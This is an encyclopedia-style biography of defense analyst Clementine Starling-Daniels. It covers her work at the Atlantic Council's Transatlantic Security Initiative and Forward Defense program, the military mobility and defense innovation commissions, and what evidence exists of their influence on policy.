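# Clementine G. Starling: career in defense policy and at the Atlantic Council

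## Who is Clementine Starling, and how did she enter US defense policy?

Clementine G. Starling-Daniels is a British-born defense policy analyst who works in the United States. She is a vice president at Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm, and a nonresident senior fellow (an affiliated expert outside the resident staff) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. She previously published as Clementine G. Starling, and both names are still used. The Atlantic Council lists a December 2021 report on US defense strategy under Starling-Daniels but uses Clementine Starling in the summary directly below.

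The Atlantic Council researches foreign and defense policy and tries to persuade governments to use its work. It describes itself as nonpartisan and argues for US leadership in the world, with the Atlantic allies at the center. Its defense programs are part of the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security, named after Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Presidents Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush. Each program is a team with its own subject, such as the Transatlantic Security Initiative, which covers NATO and European security. The Atlantic Council describes its routine work as public and private meetings, research, study trips and publications meant to shape policy. Starling worked there before she helped launch Forward Defense, the Scowcroft Center's program on US and allied defense policy, in 2020.

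### Education and early work in Britain

Most public information about Starling's early career comes from two current biographies, the Atlantic Council's *Clementine G. Starling-Daniels* and Beacon Global Strategies' *Clementine Starling-Daniels*. Both list a bachelor's degree with honors in international relations and history from the London School of Economics and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Neither gives a year for either degree.

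According to the Atlantic Council, the US National Academy of Public Administration named Starling its Herbert Roback scholar for 2022. Beacon Global Strategies places that scholarship at Georgetown, together with a Rumsfeld Graduate Fellowship. If both are right, she was probably studying for her master's around 2022, when she already held a senior job at the Council. The Council also lists a 2020 fellowship in security and defense at Young Professionals in Foreign Policy, an organization for people early in their careers. These details come from the two organizations' biographies of her, not from records from the universities or awarding bodies.

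Starling worked in the UK Parliament before her career in Washington. *Clementine G. Starling*, an author biography from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre dated May 2021, places the job in the House of Commons. Her current Atlantic Council biography lists her subjects as technology, defense, Middle East security and Ukraine. Her current Beacon Global Strategies biography describes her as supporting two unnamed Members of Parliament on legislation about infrastructure, technology policy, supply chain resilience and defense. The differences fit the two organizations, since the Atlantic Council is a foreign policy think tank and Beacon has a technology practice. A parliamentary aide could easily have covered all of these subjects.

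She also supported Britain Stronger in Europe, the main campaign for staying in the European Union in the June 2016 referendum, which it lost. The Council's biography does not specify her role, but it dates her work with NATO from 2016, so she seems to have moved from the campaign to a Washington think tank in less than a year.

### The Transatlantic Security Initiative

It is unclear exactly when Starling became deputy director of the Initiative. The Atlantic Council (2019) announced in January 2019 that Christopher Skaluba, a civilian Pentagon official for fifteen years, would become the Initiative's director. A month later, *Permanent Deterrence* (Vershbow and Breedlove 2019), a report on US forces in Europe, listed Lauren Speranza as deputy director. Starling had that title by April 2020. Unless the Initiative had two deputies at once, she took the post during those fourteen months, after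 two or three years in positions that neither biography names.

Part of the work was public-facing. According to the Atlantic Council, she supported NATO's Public Diplomacy Division, which explains the alliance to outside audiences, at the Brussels and London summits. Beacon Global Strategies adds a summit in Washington. This was probably the April 2019 meeting of NATO foreign ministers for the alliance's seventieth anniversary, since Beacon places all three events in her earlier job. By the time allied leaders held a summit in Washington in July 2024, Forward Defense was four years old. The Council may have left the 2019 meeting out of its list because it was a ministerial meeting, not a summit.

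Starling also ran task forces, which think tanks set up to answer large questions with some authority. Retired commanders and diplomats lend their experience and reputations, while staff organize the consultations and do much of the writing. The Atlantic Council credits Starling with organizing and managing three, on US force posture in Europe, military mobility, and US defense innovation adoption (getting the military to buy and use new technology, much of it commercial). Beacon Global Strategies also lists force posture and military mobility for her years at the Initiative, but it lists contested logistics and Arctic security instead of innovation adoption.

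Force posture means where a country's forces are based, in what numbers and on what terms. The Council's task force on the subject began work in September 2018 and produced the report *Permanent Deterrence*. The front matter lists Ian Brzezinski as project director, Speranza as rapporteur and Conor Rodihan as providing research support. Starling's name does not appear anywhere in the document, including the credits and the list of twelve task force members. The biographies are therefore the only evidence of her part in the project. Her absence from the report is weak evidence against them, because think tanks do not always credit the people who arrange meetings and collect comments, and neither biography claims that she wrote the report.

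The report is still relevant because the mobility project grew out of the same problem. In April 2018 Poland had offered $2 billion toward the cost of permanently hosting a US division. NATO then kept one multinational battle group in each of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, a little over 4,600 troops in all. These troops could not have stopped a Russian attack. Their purpose was to ensure that any attack drew in the whole alliance, and reinforcements would provide the real defense. Allies agreed in 2018 to have thirty ground battalions, thirty air squadrons and thirty major warships ready to fight within thirty days. As Vershbow and Breedlove pointed out, that still left up to thirty days in which Russia could seize part of a Baltic state and dare NATO to take it back.

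The task force recommended much less than Poland had requested. A permanent division would have been less flexible and would have brought families, schools and hospitals with it. It might also have split the allies over the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997, in which NATO promised no "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces." Instead, the task force proposed that the United States make its headquarters in Poznan a permanent division headquarters, rotate one brigade continuously through Poland, and send another armored brigade to Germany, with battalions going regularly to Poland and the Baltic states.

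All of this depended on reinforcements arriving in time, and Vershbow and Breedlove found one of the larger gaps in how the alliance would move them. Its newer members lacked standardized infrastructure, and its western members had not modernized theirs for large movements to the east. Convoys faced delays at borders, and planners could not count on roads, bridges and railways to carry heavy equipment along an entire route.

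### "Moving Out"

In April 2019, two months after that report, the Council set up a second task force on the movement problem alone. Starling's work on it is the best-documented part of her early career. The co-chairs were General Curtis Scaparrotti, NATO's supreme allied commander in Europe until May 2019, and Colleen Bell, a former US ambassador to Hungary. The cover of the task force's report, *Moving Out*, lists them first, followed by Wayne Schroeder as project director, Starling as project rapporteur and Rodihan, again in research support. A rapporteur records a task force's deliberations and helps write its report. The Council stated that Schroeder, Starling and Rodihan wrote this one in consultation with the members.

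The group spent a year consulting officials from NATO, the European Union and national governments. *Moving out* (Schroeder, Starling and Rodihan, 2020) assessed what each had done to speed up military movement and where gaps remained. The Council billed it as the first study to cover the full scope of the subject.

The Atlantic Council's *NATO's defense depends on mobility* recounts the history Scaparrotti gave at the online launch on April 23, 2020, and that history helps explain why the subject needed a year. During the Cold War, NATO kept large permanent forces close to where it expected to fight. In the 1990s and 2000s it turned to smaller expeditions in the Balkans and the Middle East, and moving an army across Europe was no longer urgent. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO placed small units in the east with larger forces behind them. That arrangement deters an attack only if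 the larger forces can get there, and most of the obstacles are under civilian control. Transport ministries own the bridges, and customs and interior officials control the borders.

General Christopher Cavoli, then commander of US Army Europe, told the same audience that Poland had cut the notice it required for allied equipment crossing its border from thirty days to five, and the Baltic states from fifteen to five. He estimated that clearance times had fallen by about a third overall. Scaparrotti was more cautious, saying that changing the rules on border crossings alone had taken almost three years and that new rules have little effect until border guards know about them.

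Bell set out the main recommendations at the launch:

- a structured political dialogue between NATO and the EU, so that the two organizations share information and coordinate what they do;
- new working groups and coordination centers;
- EU money for projects that serve civilian as well as military traffic;
- national infrastructure spending that meets military requirements and takes cyber resilience seriously;
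- more exercises, which expose problems that nobody notices on paper.

These measures mostly concern budgets and coordination between bureaucracies rather than conventional military matters, which makes them easy to endorse but slow to carry out. Bell warned that the efforts would probably stall without sustained political attention. The timing was also poor because European governments had just closed their borders against COVID-19. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute, who moderated the discussion, noted that EU countries had been considering cutting mobility funding to zero even before the pandemic.

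On April 22, the day the report came out, Starling made the case publicly in an article for the trade publication Defense One, "Europe Was Just Getting Better at Moving Militaries." According to the Atlantic Council's summary, she credited Europe with real gains since 2014, described the weaknesses that the pandemic had added, and urged European governments to take four steps: make mobility a high-level priority, invest more in military and dual-use infrastructure, agree on which problems are short-term and which are long-term, and put cyber resilience near the top of their priorities. Dual-use infrastructure means roads, bridges and railways that serve both armies and ordinary traffic. The recommendations on infrastructure and cyber resilience come from the report. The other two address national governments more directly than Bell's list, which emphasized NATO and the EU as institutions.

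In a foreword to the Council's follow-up study, Gaubert, Geay and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing land military mobility in Europe*, Schroeder wrote that the 2020 report had prompted discussion in European capitals and "successfully encouraged" the EU to fund mobility in its budget for 2021 to 2027. Schroeder directed the project, so this is a participant's assessment. Schake's remark also implies that the money was already under negotiation before the report appeared. The report may well have strengthened the case for keeping the money, but it is hard to show that it did more.

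The 2025 follow-up study suggests that the 2020 task force had picked the right problems and that Europe had solved only some of them. Gaubert and colleagues found that some border crossings still required up to a month's notice, and that rail systems differed so much that trains had to change engines at every border. These findings don't contradict Cavoli's figures for Poland and the Baltic states, since a convoy moves at the pace of the slowest country on its route. The task had also grown. NATO's plans after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 call for more than half a million personnel available within 30 to 180 days, and the accession of Finland and Sweden lengthened the distances and added borders. The study also proposed a regular joint seminar on mobility infrastructure for NATO and EU military staff, which Schroeder presented as an improvement on the 2020 call for a standing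 dialogue.

### Toward US defense policy

Starling's subject in these years was formally European security, but both task forces dealt with how many US troops the Pentagon should keep in Europe, where to put them and how to send more in a crisis. Moving into US defense policy was therefore a small step, and her titles show the change over about a year. The Atlantic Council's notice of the Defense One article listed her as deputy director of both the Transatlantic Security Initiative and Forward Defense, which had not yet had its public launch. By November 2020, when BBC World News interviewed her about the US election, her post at the Transatlantic Security Initiative had been reduced to a fellowship. The Atlantic Council's *Starling interviewed on the US election and Europe in BBC World News* (2020) quotes her as warning that there was "no 'reset button'" for transatlantic relations, though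 she expected Joe Biden to make rebuilding the allies' trust a priority.

The JAPCC biography of May 2021 no longer lists a post at the Initiative. It lists Starling as a resident fellow and deputy director of Forward Defense. Her research interests now begin with competition with China and Russia, and include US defense policy and transatlantic security. She still worked on NATO, and the same page lists an article she wrote with Owen Daniels on how the alliance could keep command of its forces when Russia is trying to disrupt that command.

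## How did Forward Defense begin, and was she its founding director?

The Atlantic Council launched Forward Defense on June 2, 2020, with Starling as deputy director (Atlantic Council, 2020). She became director around the start of November 2022. Beacon Global Strategies calls her the program's "founding director," which may be right if it means she was the first person to hold the title, but is wrong if it means she was in charge from the beginning.

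### Why the Scowcroft Center wanted a defense program

Before 2020 the Scowcroft Center had four main programs. Two covered Europe and Asia, one covered cybersecurity, and one studied long-term trends and strategy. None focused mainly on US defense policy, so the Transatlantic Security Initiative had handled questions about American forces in Europe.

The Atlantic Council's *The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security* (2020), the center's annual report, set out the plan to fill this gap with a "full-scope US and global defense policy effort." The center also planned two new programs on broader strategy. Its priorities for the year were competition with China, the rules-based international system, and new technology with military uses. A defense program could contribute most on China and technology. The Council published the report seven weeks after the launch, but the text describes the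 launch as a future event, so staff had probably written it by the spring.

The Pentagon had already shifted its focus from two decades of counterterrorism to competition with China and Russia in its 2018 National Defense Strategy. The Council gave Forward Defense the similar purpose of helping the United States and its allies "contend with great power rivals and maintain favorable balances of power."

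The name came from the Cold War, when "forward defense" meant meeting a Soviet attack at the West German border instead of falling back. General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who sat on the Council's board, said at the launch that defending forward would now be "a profoundly different strategic and operational endeavor." He wanted the program to work out what the term should mean today.

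The program began with four lines of work:

- foresight, meaning studies of the long-term trends and technologies likely to shape future conflict;
- defense strategy and policy toward rival powers, including what allies could contribute;
- operational concepts (ideas about how forces would fight), along with the capabilities and force posture needed to carry them out;
- the defense industry, and how American and allied companies could work together more closely.

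The annual report had also listed emerging defense technology as a separate subject. The launch announcement did not, which is a little odd given how prominent technology later became in the program's work.

### Wargames, forecasts and fiction

The Council promised three main methods: scenario-based forecasting, wargames, and fiction and the creative arts. In scenario-based forecasting, analysts describe several possible futures and consider what each would require. In a wargame, players take opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, which can expose plans that depend on the enemy's cooperation. Fiction and the creative arts were an unusual choice for a defense program, but the Atlantic Council (2020) argued in its invitation to the opening event that stories can show how people and institutions respond to complicated problems.

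That event, "War Stories from the Future," took place online on the afternoon of the launch. The Atlantic Council's *War stories from the future* summarizes the discussion. In his keynote, Cartwright recommended that the US military buy larger numbers of cheaper systems instead of relying on a few expensive ones, make more use of people and machines working together, and build equipment that can switch between missions. He also said it should become more resilient, because cyberattacks and COVID-19 had shown that the United States was no longer a safe rear area.

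The panel included the novelists Max Brooks and August Cole, both fellows of the new program, and Valerie Jackson, who ran a center for innovation and creativity at Marine Corps University. Brooks argued that the 1991 Gulf War had been a disaster for the United States because it taught other countries not to fight the US military on the battlefield. They had spent the decades since looking for other ways to fight, he said, with more imagination than American planners had shown. Cole thought fiction was most useful for exposing shared assumptions that nobody examines. Neither argument means that a story can predict anything, and a novel can make even an unlikely future vivid, so the method is better suited to raising questions than to choosing between policies.

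Starling's role was to field questions from the audience, while Steven Grundman, a senior fellow, moderated. According to the Council, POLITICO's Morning Defense briefing mentioned the launch that day and repeated the program's statement of purpose.

### Speaking for the program

As deputy director, Starling soon began appearing in the media under the program's name. In a BBC interview on November 6, 2020, she was still discussing her earlier subject, transatlantic relations. She said there was no reset button for the relationship and called the previous four years "very, very challenging" for it.

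On February 11, 2021, she appeared on Government Matters, a television program about the federal government, to discuss what the next National Defense Strategy should contain. The interview built on *How the US can regain the advantage in its next National Defense Strategy* (Starling-Daniels and Crouch, 2021), published eight days earlier. The article called for "a paradigm adjustment, not a shift," treating the 2018 strategy as a turning point that its successor should build on.

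The Atlantic Council's *Starling interviewed by Government Matters on the next National Defense Strategy* (2021) gives her main argument, that the Pentagon was thinking about great-power competition too narrowly, as a matter of advanced weapons and major war. She said it also needed to prepare for hybrid threats, hostile acts that stay below the level of conventional war. This was close to Brooks's point about enemies who avoid the battlefield. Starling added that threats abroad and at home now "bleed together" while separate departments deal with them. She wanted the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, to agree on who would handle which threats and with what resources.

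She also wanted the United States to strengthen its alliances in the Indo-Pacific, turn partners such as India and Indonesia into allies, and persuade all of them to work together against China. India and Indonesia were the hardest part because both have long stayed out of formal alliances, and the Council's summary does not explain what would persuade them to join one.

By December 2021 Starling was arguing for a bigger change. *Seizing the Advantage* (Starling, Wetzel and Trotti, 2021), the program's full proposal for the strategy, has a section headed "A Paradigm Shift." The change was smaller than that heading suggests, since the report again called for the Pentagon to compete across the whole range between peace and war.

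The Biden administration published its strategy on October 27, 2022. In comments that day and over the following weeks, Starling welcomed its greater attention to gray-zone threats (hostile acts short of war) and its emphasis on allies. She also approved of it ranking China as the top threat and Russia as an "acute" but lesser danger, though she thought it might underestimate how long the Russian threat would last.

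She mainly objected that the strategy took on too much and defined its central ideas too loosely. "Integrated deterrence," for example, would be hard to achieve unless the whole Defense Department understood which hostile acts it was supposed to deter. She also doubted that the administration's proposed defense budget of $773 billion would be enough. It was about $30 billion more than the year before, but she pointed out that it was a cut after inflation.

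In the same collection of comments, Thomas Warrick, a senior fellow in her program and a former Homeland Security official, addressed the problem she had raised on television. He found that the strategy still did not make clear when the Pentagon would help Homeland Security defend pipelines, power grids and banks, so on that point, at least, the administration had not followed her recommendation.

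### When she became director

These comments also help to date her promotion. The Atlantic Council gave her title as deputy director on October 27 and again the following week, when she and three colleagues published an annotated copy of the strategy. *Does the Biden administration's National Defense Strategy make the grade?*, which the Council's list of scorecards dates to November 8, lists her as "Director, Forward Defense practice."

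Taken at face value, the three titles put the change within about a week. But her colleagues may have kept using her old title after the change, or someone may have corrected the scorecard later. If so, the next firm date is April 17, 2023, when the Atlantic Council's *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* lists a Defense News article she wrote as director. The Atlantic Council's *Starling joins Irregular Warfare Initiative podcast to discuss gray zone conflict* (2023), a notice for a podcast in May, uses the same title. Early November 2022 is still the best estimate, because the scorecard's title fits all the later evidence.

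The leadership above her changed at around the same time. Barry Pavel directed the Scowcroft Center at the launch, with Matthew Kroenig as his deputy. In February 2023 the Atlantic Council named Kroenig senior director and said he had been acting director, so Pavel had already left the post. Starling's promotion may have been part of the same reorganization.

Starling was deputy director of Forward Defense in April 2020, before its public launch, and the Council still gave her that title in October and December 2021. She also kept a post in her old program, the Transatlantic Security Initiative. *Seizing the Advantage* still lists her as a resident fellow there, although the JAPCC biography had left that post out. The paper also describes her as a master's candidate at Georgetown, which confirms that she was studying for the degree while helping to run Forward Defense.

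### What "founding director" can mean

When it launched the program, the Atlantic Council announced that Pavel and Kroenig would oversee it. Starling, after four years in the Transatlantic Security Initiative, would be its deputy director and one of its senior leaders. Two other staff members, Christian Trotti and Mark Massa, would support all parts of the work. The Council said the two had played a key role in the center's defense work for the previous year and a half, so some of the groundwork was under way while Starling was still working mainly on NATO. Trotti's biography in *Seizing the Advantage* describes him as one of the "lead action officers in building" the program.

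Starling therefore did not found Forward Defense alone, and she was not its director in 2020. But she was on the team before the public launch and was the most senior person named who was not also running the whole Scowcroft Center. Because Pavel and Kroenig were responsible for several other programs, she probably did much of the daily management, though the evidence is only suggestive. Her December 2021 biography describes her as overseeing "the Initiative's programming and research," which could refer to Forward Defense or could be left over from a description of her previous job.

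She may also have been the first person with the title of director. At the launch, the Council named two leaders of the larger center who would oversee Forward Defense, but no director for the program itself. The Council pages that list her as deputy director don't name anyone else as director. If the post was empty until November 2022, "founding director" fairly describes someone who helped to start the program and later became its first director, though it leaves out the years in between.

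The Atlantic Council's biography of Starling calls her the former director of Forward Defense rather than its founding director, and describes her earlier work as "prior to launching" the program. That wording is accurate as long as readers don't take it to mean that she launched the program alone. Beacon Global Strategies calls her the "founding director" in her staff biography and in its announcement of her hiring. An advisory firm has an obvious reason to present a new vice president's experience favorably, though "founding director" is also common shorthand on a résumé.

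### The director's job

According to her Atlantic Council biography online in May 2025, when she was still director, Starling-Daniels shaped the Scowcroft Center's research agenda on US defense, led nine staff and forty fellows, and produced her own analysis. The current version lists ten staff and forty fellows. Either staff figure suggests that Forward Defense had grown considerably since its launch, when the announcement named only three people below Pavel and Kroenig, though it may not have listed everyone.

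Most of the people she led were therefore not employees in the usual sense. A think tank's fellows often have other jobs and contribute an article, a report or a public appearance when their subject comes up. Forward Defense's have included Rachel Whitlark, a professor who studies nuclear weapons, and Michael Groen, a retired Marine general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Scowcroft Center also hosts serving officers for a year at a time. One of them, Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Tyson Wetzel, was a lead author of *Seizing the Advantage*. This gives a small staff access to a lot of experience, but the director has to find work that suits people who do not depend on her for a salary.

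Her biographies differ most on money. The Council's does not mention it, while Beacon Global Strategies credits her with raising funds and managing multimillion-dollar budgets over several years. Beacon also says she worked closely with the military services and the Pentagon offices responsible for buying equipment and for research. She did not raise all the money herself, at least in the early years. Trotti's duties in 2021 included business development, which at a think tank usually means finding sponsors.

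The Atlantic Council lists Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, as the foundational sponsor of the program's commission on defense innovation adoption. Other sponsors included Palantir, Epirus and Applied Intuition. These companies sell technology to the Pentagon, and the commission studied how the Pentagon could buy commercial technology faster. Under the Council's policy on intellectual independence, donors do not determine what its reports conclude. That leaves open how much donors' interests affect which subjects get studied, and the director of Forward Defense both set the research agenda and helped raise the money for it.

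## What did she and the program produce, and what effect did it have?

Between 2021 and May 2025 Starling co-wrote papers on space, military bases, the National Defense Strategy and special operations forces. Forward Defense also ran two commissions on military technology, whose reports other people wrote. The evidence of influence on policy is stronger for the commissions than for her papers, but most of it shows only that Congress and the Pentagon did something similar to what the commissions had recommended.

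### Space, bases and defense strategy

In *The future of security in space*, published in April 2021, Starling, Massa and colleagues argued that space was moving from an age of exploration into one of commerce and military competition, and that strategies lasting a single administration were too short to shape it. They proposed a thirty-year plan in three stages, ending in 2050.

Their most ambitious proposal was to replace the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basis of international space law, which they considered unsuited to an economy in space. The United States would work toward this gradually. A presidential envoy would first promote rules of good behavior, an international body like the one for civil aviation would follow, and the new treaty would come last. They also wanted a collective security alliance of like-minded spacefaring countries. But a universal treaty needs Chinese and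 Russian consent, which an alliance against those two countries would make harder to get. The plan would include competitors in the early talks on rules, but that does not remove the problem.

In August 2021 Starling returned to force posture, writing the policy memo *A new strategy for US global defense posture* with three co-authors (Crouch, Pavel and colleagues, 2021). It proposed basing forces according to how far and how fast they can move. Aircraft, missile units and tankers would stay where they could reach several regions in a crisis. Armored brigades, which are slow to ship, would be based permanently near where they might fight. The Council's 2019 task force on Europe had preferred to rotate a brigade through Poland, but Starling and her co-authors thought permanent basing would save the cost of constant rotation.

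To do this, they were willing to accept more risk in the Middle East. They also wanted a "latticed" defense, in which allies work with each other as well as with Washington. South Korea, for example, could provide more ground troops and cheap autonomous weapons to slow a North Korean attack until American reinforcements arrived.

The lattice reappeared that December in *Seizing the Advantage*. Starling and her colleagues proposed moving forces from the Middle East to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and involving allies in war planning from the start under a "Combined Warfighting Concept." They also said which weapons to buy and which to give up to afford them.

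Their most contentious proposal was for the Pentagon to take offensive action in the gray zone, especially in cyberspace and the information environment. They wanted this to be "consistent with American values," a limit that leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever approves an operation. China or Russia might also see an American operation as an act of war even if Washington did not.

### Special operations forces

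In two reports, Starling applied the same gray-zone argument to special operations forces. In *Stealth, speed, and adaptability*, Starling and Marine (2024) argued that two decades of counterterrorism had left policymakers thinking of these forces mainly as raiders. They also train foreign troops, gather intelligence, work with local officials and run influence campaigns, often years before a war. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, for instance, American, British and other allied special operators helped train Ukraine's military.

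Starling and Marine wanted commanders to use these forces earlier, and often in support of diplomats. They called for more investment in civil affairs (work with foreign civilians and officials), for which special operations had only one brigade. They also wanted clearer measures of success, but admitted that prevention is very hard to measure.

The second report, published in January 2025, looked ten years ahead. Starling-Daniels and Luetkefend (2025), in *The Next Decade of Strategic Competition*, expected most of the US military to concentrate on Europe and the Indo-Pacific, with no large increase in money or recruits. Special operators could therefore do more elsewhere. The authors proposed five uses for them:

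- watching what rivals do around the world;
- entangling those rivals in competition so that it does not escalate into war;
- helping allies and partners to resist attack;
- connecting the military services with each other and with civilian agencies;
- trying out new technology for the rest of the military.

The second is the least certain to work, because an operation meant to distract a rival could also provoke it. The paper also promised these benefits "at a low cost" but left the forces' finances to future research.

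Both reports acknowledge support from the Pentagon's office for special operations and low-intensity conflict. Part of that office's job is to argue for special operations inside the Defense Department, and the 2024 report warned against cutting them. This is a reason to seek a second opinion on whether these forces need more money, though it doesn't show that the office shaped the conclusions. Starling had been making the gray-zone argument since early 2021.

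In Defense One's *Too few planners understand what special operators can do today* (2024), Starling and General James Cartwright wrote that it would be a mistake to underinvest in special operations. They quoted Christopher Maier, who headed the office that sponsored the report, on how much these forces achieved with less than 2 percent of the defense budget. (Starling and Marine had put the share at 3 percent.) The article mentions the report but not who paid for it.

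### Questions for Congress

In April 2025 Starling and Luetkefend wrote about the second Trump administration's plans for the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued interim guidance to replace the 2022 National Defense Strategy. The guidance was classified, so they relied on press reports that it put China and homeland defense ahead of everything else.

In *Questions Congress should ask about DOD 'peace through strength' plan* (2025), Starling-Daniels and Luetkefend asked what the slogan would mean in practice, how forces and bases would change, whether the military's role on the Mexican border was permanent, and who would pay. They considered the last question the most important, because the strategy could not work if Congress kept passing stopgap budgets.

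They expected Europe to lose the most. They wrote that the United States should still provide what Europeans would struggle to produce, such as bombers, space systems and command networks, but that Europe should expect to handle most of the fighting on land. In 2021 Starling and her co-authors had wanted to station American armored brigades permanently in priority regions. The 2025 article mostly predicted what the administration would do, so it doesn't necessarily mean she had changed her mind.

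### Artificial intelligence in her own writing

AI comes up in most of these papers, usually as one technology among several, but the April 2025 article doesn't discuss it. Starling co-wrote them all, so they show positions she was willing to put her name to, but it is impossible to tell which ideas were hers.

The most concrete proposal, in the 2021 posture memo, was to invest more in AI so that one crew could control several cheap, partly autonomous machines. Crouch and colleagues thought the military could no longer afford one or more crews for every aircraft and ship. Uncrewed vessels and aircraft might, for example, deter China's Maritime Militia, which harasses other countries' ships in disputed waters. *Seizing the Advantage* predicted more broadly that the side better able to use data would probably win future wars.

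The special operations reports emphasize speed. Starling and Marine wanted operators to achieve "cognitive overmatch," or making informed decisions faster than the enemy, and thought AI could help by reducing how much an operator has to keep track of. In Defense One, Starling and Cartwright wrote that special operators already "enable missions through AI and engineering support."

In 2025, Starling and Luetkefend thought Special Operations Command could test AI for surveillance, electronic warfare and cyber operations before the other services adopted it, because the command has its own authority to buy equipment and keeps its buyers close to its users. They recommended that special operators keep looking for "the best ways for employing AI for decision advantage."

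Their main example was Project Maven, the Pentagon's leading AI program for detecting targets. They said special operations forces had launched it, but Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set it up in 2017, and special operators were among its first users. The example still supports their point about early testing, but it is weaker evidence that special operations can start such a program.

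All these passages treat AI as something the United States needs to adopt quickly, mainly to keep up with China. They do not discuss what should happen when the software picks out the wrong target, or how an operator can check its work while trying to decide faster.

### The Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption

The Council set up its first technology commission in 2022. The co-chairs were Mark Esper, defense secretary in the first Trump administration, and Deborah Lee James, Air Force secretary under President Obama. *Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption Interim Report* (Lofgren, McNamara and Modigliani, 2023) presented the commission's first recommendations in April 2023. The final version, *Atlantic Council Commission on Defense Innovation Adoption* (McNamara, Modigliani and colleagues, 2024), was published on January 16, 2024.

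Neither report lists Starling as an author, and she is not one of the four staff members credited in the final report. The Atlantic Council says in her biography that she organized and managed the work. The commission also had an executive director, Stephen Rodriguez, so she probably supervised the project while he and the staff ran it from day to day.

Esper and James wrote in the foreword that the United States had "an innovation adoption problem," not an innovation problem. American companies led in fields such as AI, but the Pentagon was slow to buy what they made. Its purchasing rules dated from when it was the world's largest funder of research. By 2020 the whole federal government paid for less than a fifth of American research and development. Many companies built a working prototype for the military but never got a production contract, a gap the industry calls the valley of death.

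The commission made ten recommendations. Four would simplify the Pentagon's budget and give officials more freedom to move money between products. Another four would make it easier for technology companies and their investors to work with the military. The other two were to copy the Space Development Agency's fast methods and to rewrite the military's process for deciding what it needs.

The recommendation on moving money shows why reform is slow. The Pentagon budgets for hundreds of separate programs well before it spends the money. If a better product appears during the year, officials need approval from Congress to shift a large sum to it. McNamara and colleagues wanted to keep the same dollar limits but have the Pentagon only notify Congress of its plans. Lawmakers would then have thirty days to ask for a briefing or reject the move.

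The appropriations committees would have to make this change in the statement that accompanies their spending bills. They can currently block a transfer by doing nothing, but under the proposal they would have to act in time to stop it. The commission was therefore asking them to give up some of their power.

### The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare

The second commission dealt with software-defined warfare, an approach that treats software, and the ability to update it quickly, as central to military capability. Esper co-chaired again, with Christine Fox, a former acting deputy defense secretary, and Mung Chiang, the president of Purdue University. Whitney McNamara and Peter Modigliani, who had worked on both earlier reports, wrote the final report with Tate Nurkin. The Atlantic Council published it on March 27, 2025.

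The first commission had already described the obstacle, which is that the Pentagon organizes its purchases around hardware, making it hard to add frequent software updates. The new report recommended that the Defense Department adopt modern software practices and build them into the equipment it already has. Ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, so changing only how the military buys new ones would take a long time to have an effect.

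Starling directed the program while it hosted this commission, but her part in the report's contents is unclear. Fox, Rodriguez and the three authors spoke at a press briefing the day before publication, according to the Defense Writers Group's transcript, *The Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (2025). Mark Massa, the program's deputy director, introduced them. The report's proposals, including those on AI, are therefore not evidence of Starling's views.

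### Did the commissions change policy?

Beacon Global Strategies credits the two commissions with advancing reform of how the Pentagon buys equipment. McNamara and colleagues wrote that by November 2023, Congress or the Pentagon had carried out, fully or in part, six of the first commission's ten recommendations. In October 2024, the Atlantic Council published slides from the commission that matched its recommendations with government actions. The table gives five examples.

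| What the commission recommended | What it listed as progress |
|---|---|
| The Defense Innovation Unit should report to the deputy defense secretary | The defense secretary made the unit report to him |
| $250 million to expand the use of technologies that succeed in demonstrations | A House appropriations bill included $220 million for the unit to field new equipment |
| Five purchasing offices should manage money across a range of products | The Navy chose one office to explore the idea, and a House committee asked for a briefing |
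| A team should redesign the process for setting military requirements | Section 811 of the annual defense policy act dealt with the subject, and a House committee requested a study |
| Notice to Congress should replace prior approval for moving money | A separate commission on Pentagon budgeting recommended a change |

Congress and the Pentagon were clearly moving in the commission's direction. But the slides quote no law or official crediting the commission, and several entries are only briefings, studies or bills that had passed one stage. The slides mark two other proposals as missing from the final bill. Counting another commission's recommendation as progress is especially generous, since a recommendation shows that experts agreed, not that any rules changed.

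The best case for influence involves the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. A few weeks before the interim report, Esper and James argued in The Hill that the unit should report to the deputy secretary. In early April 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made it report directly to him. The timing makes it possible that their article helped, but the idea was not new, since they had written of "restoring" the unit's direct line to the Pentagon's leadership, and Austin did not choose the arrangement they proposed.

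Both commissions got attention. C4ISRNET's *Defense innovation hindered by Cold War era practices, experts say* (2024) covered the first one's final report on the day it came out. In April 2025 the Atlantic Council noted that the trade magazine National Defense and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, had published articles about the second. The university's article is more interesting because its readers are the people who would have to change how they work, though it isn't evidence that they did.

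Beacon's claim is fair if it means that the commissions helped build support for reforms already under discussion. The evidence does not show that they caused any particular law or decision. There is less evidence about the effect of the papers Starling wrote herself. According to the Atlantic Council, three of the space strategy's authors presented it at an industry workshop in July 2021, but a presentation is weak evidence of an effect on policy.

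### Sponsors and independence

Some of the first commission's sponsors also had people on it. Booz Allen Hamilton was the foundational sponsor, and Steven Escaravage, who led its AI work, was an industry commissioner. So was Wendy Anderson of Palantir. The final report lists the industry commissioners separately from the others.

It makes sense to include them because companies know best why they give up on selling to the Pentagon. But they can also favor solutions that suit their business, and the commission recommended changes that would help such companies, including lighter accounting rules and a larger share of the defense budget for buying equipment.

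The Council's answer is its policy on intellectual independence. The version printed in *Seizing the Advantage* rules out donor control and makes the authors "solely responsible" for a report's analysis and recommendations. That protects authors from a donor who wants to dictate a result, but it helps less when a sponsor's employee sits on the commission and can argue for a recommendation as part of its normal work.

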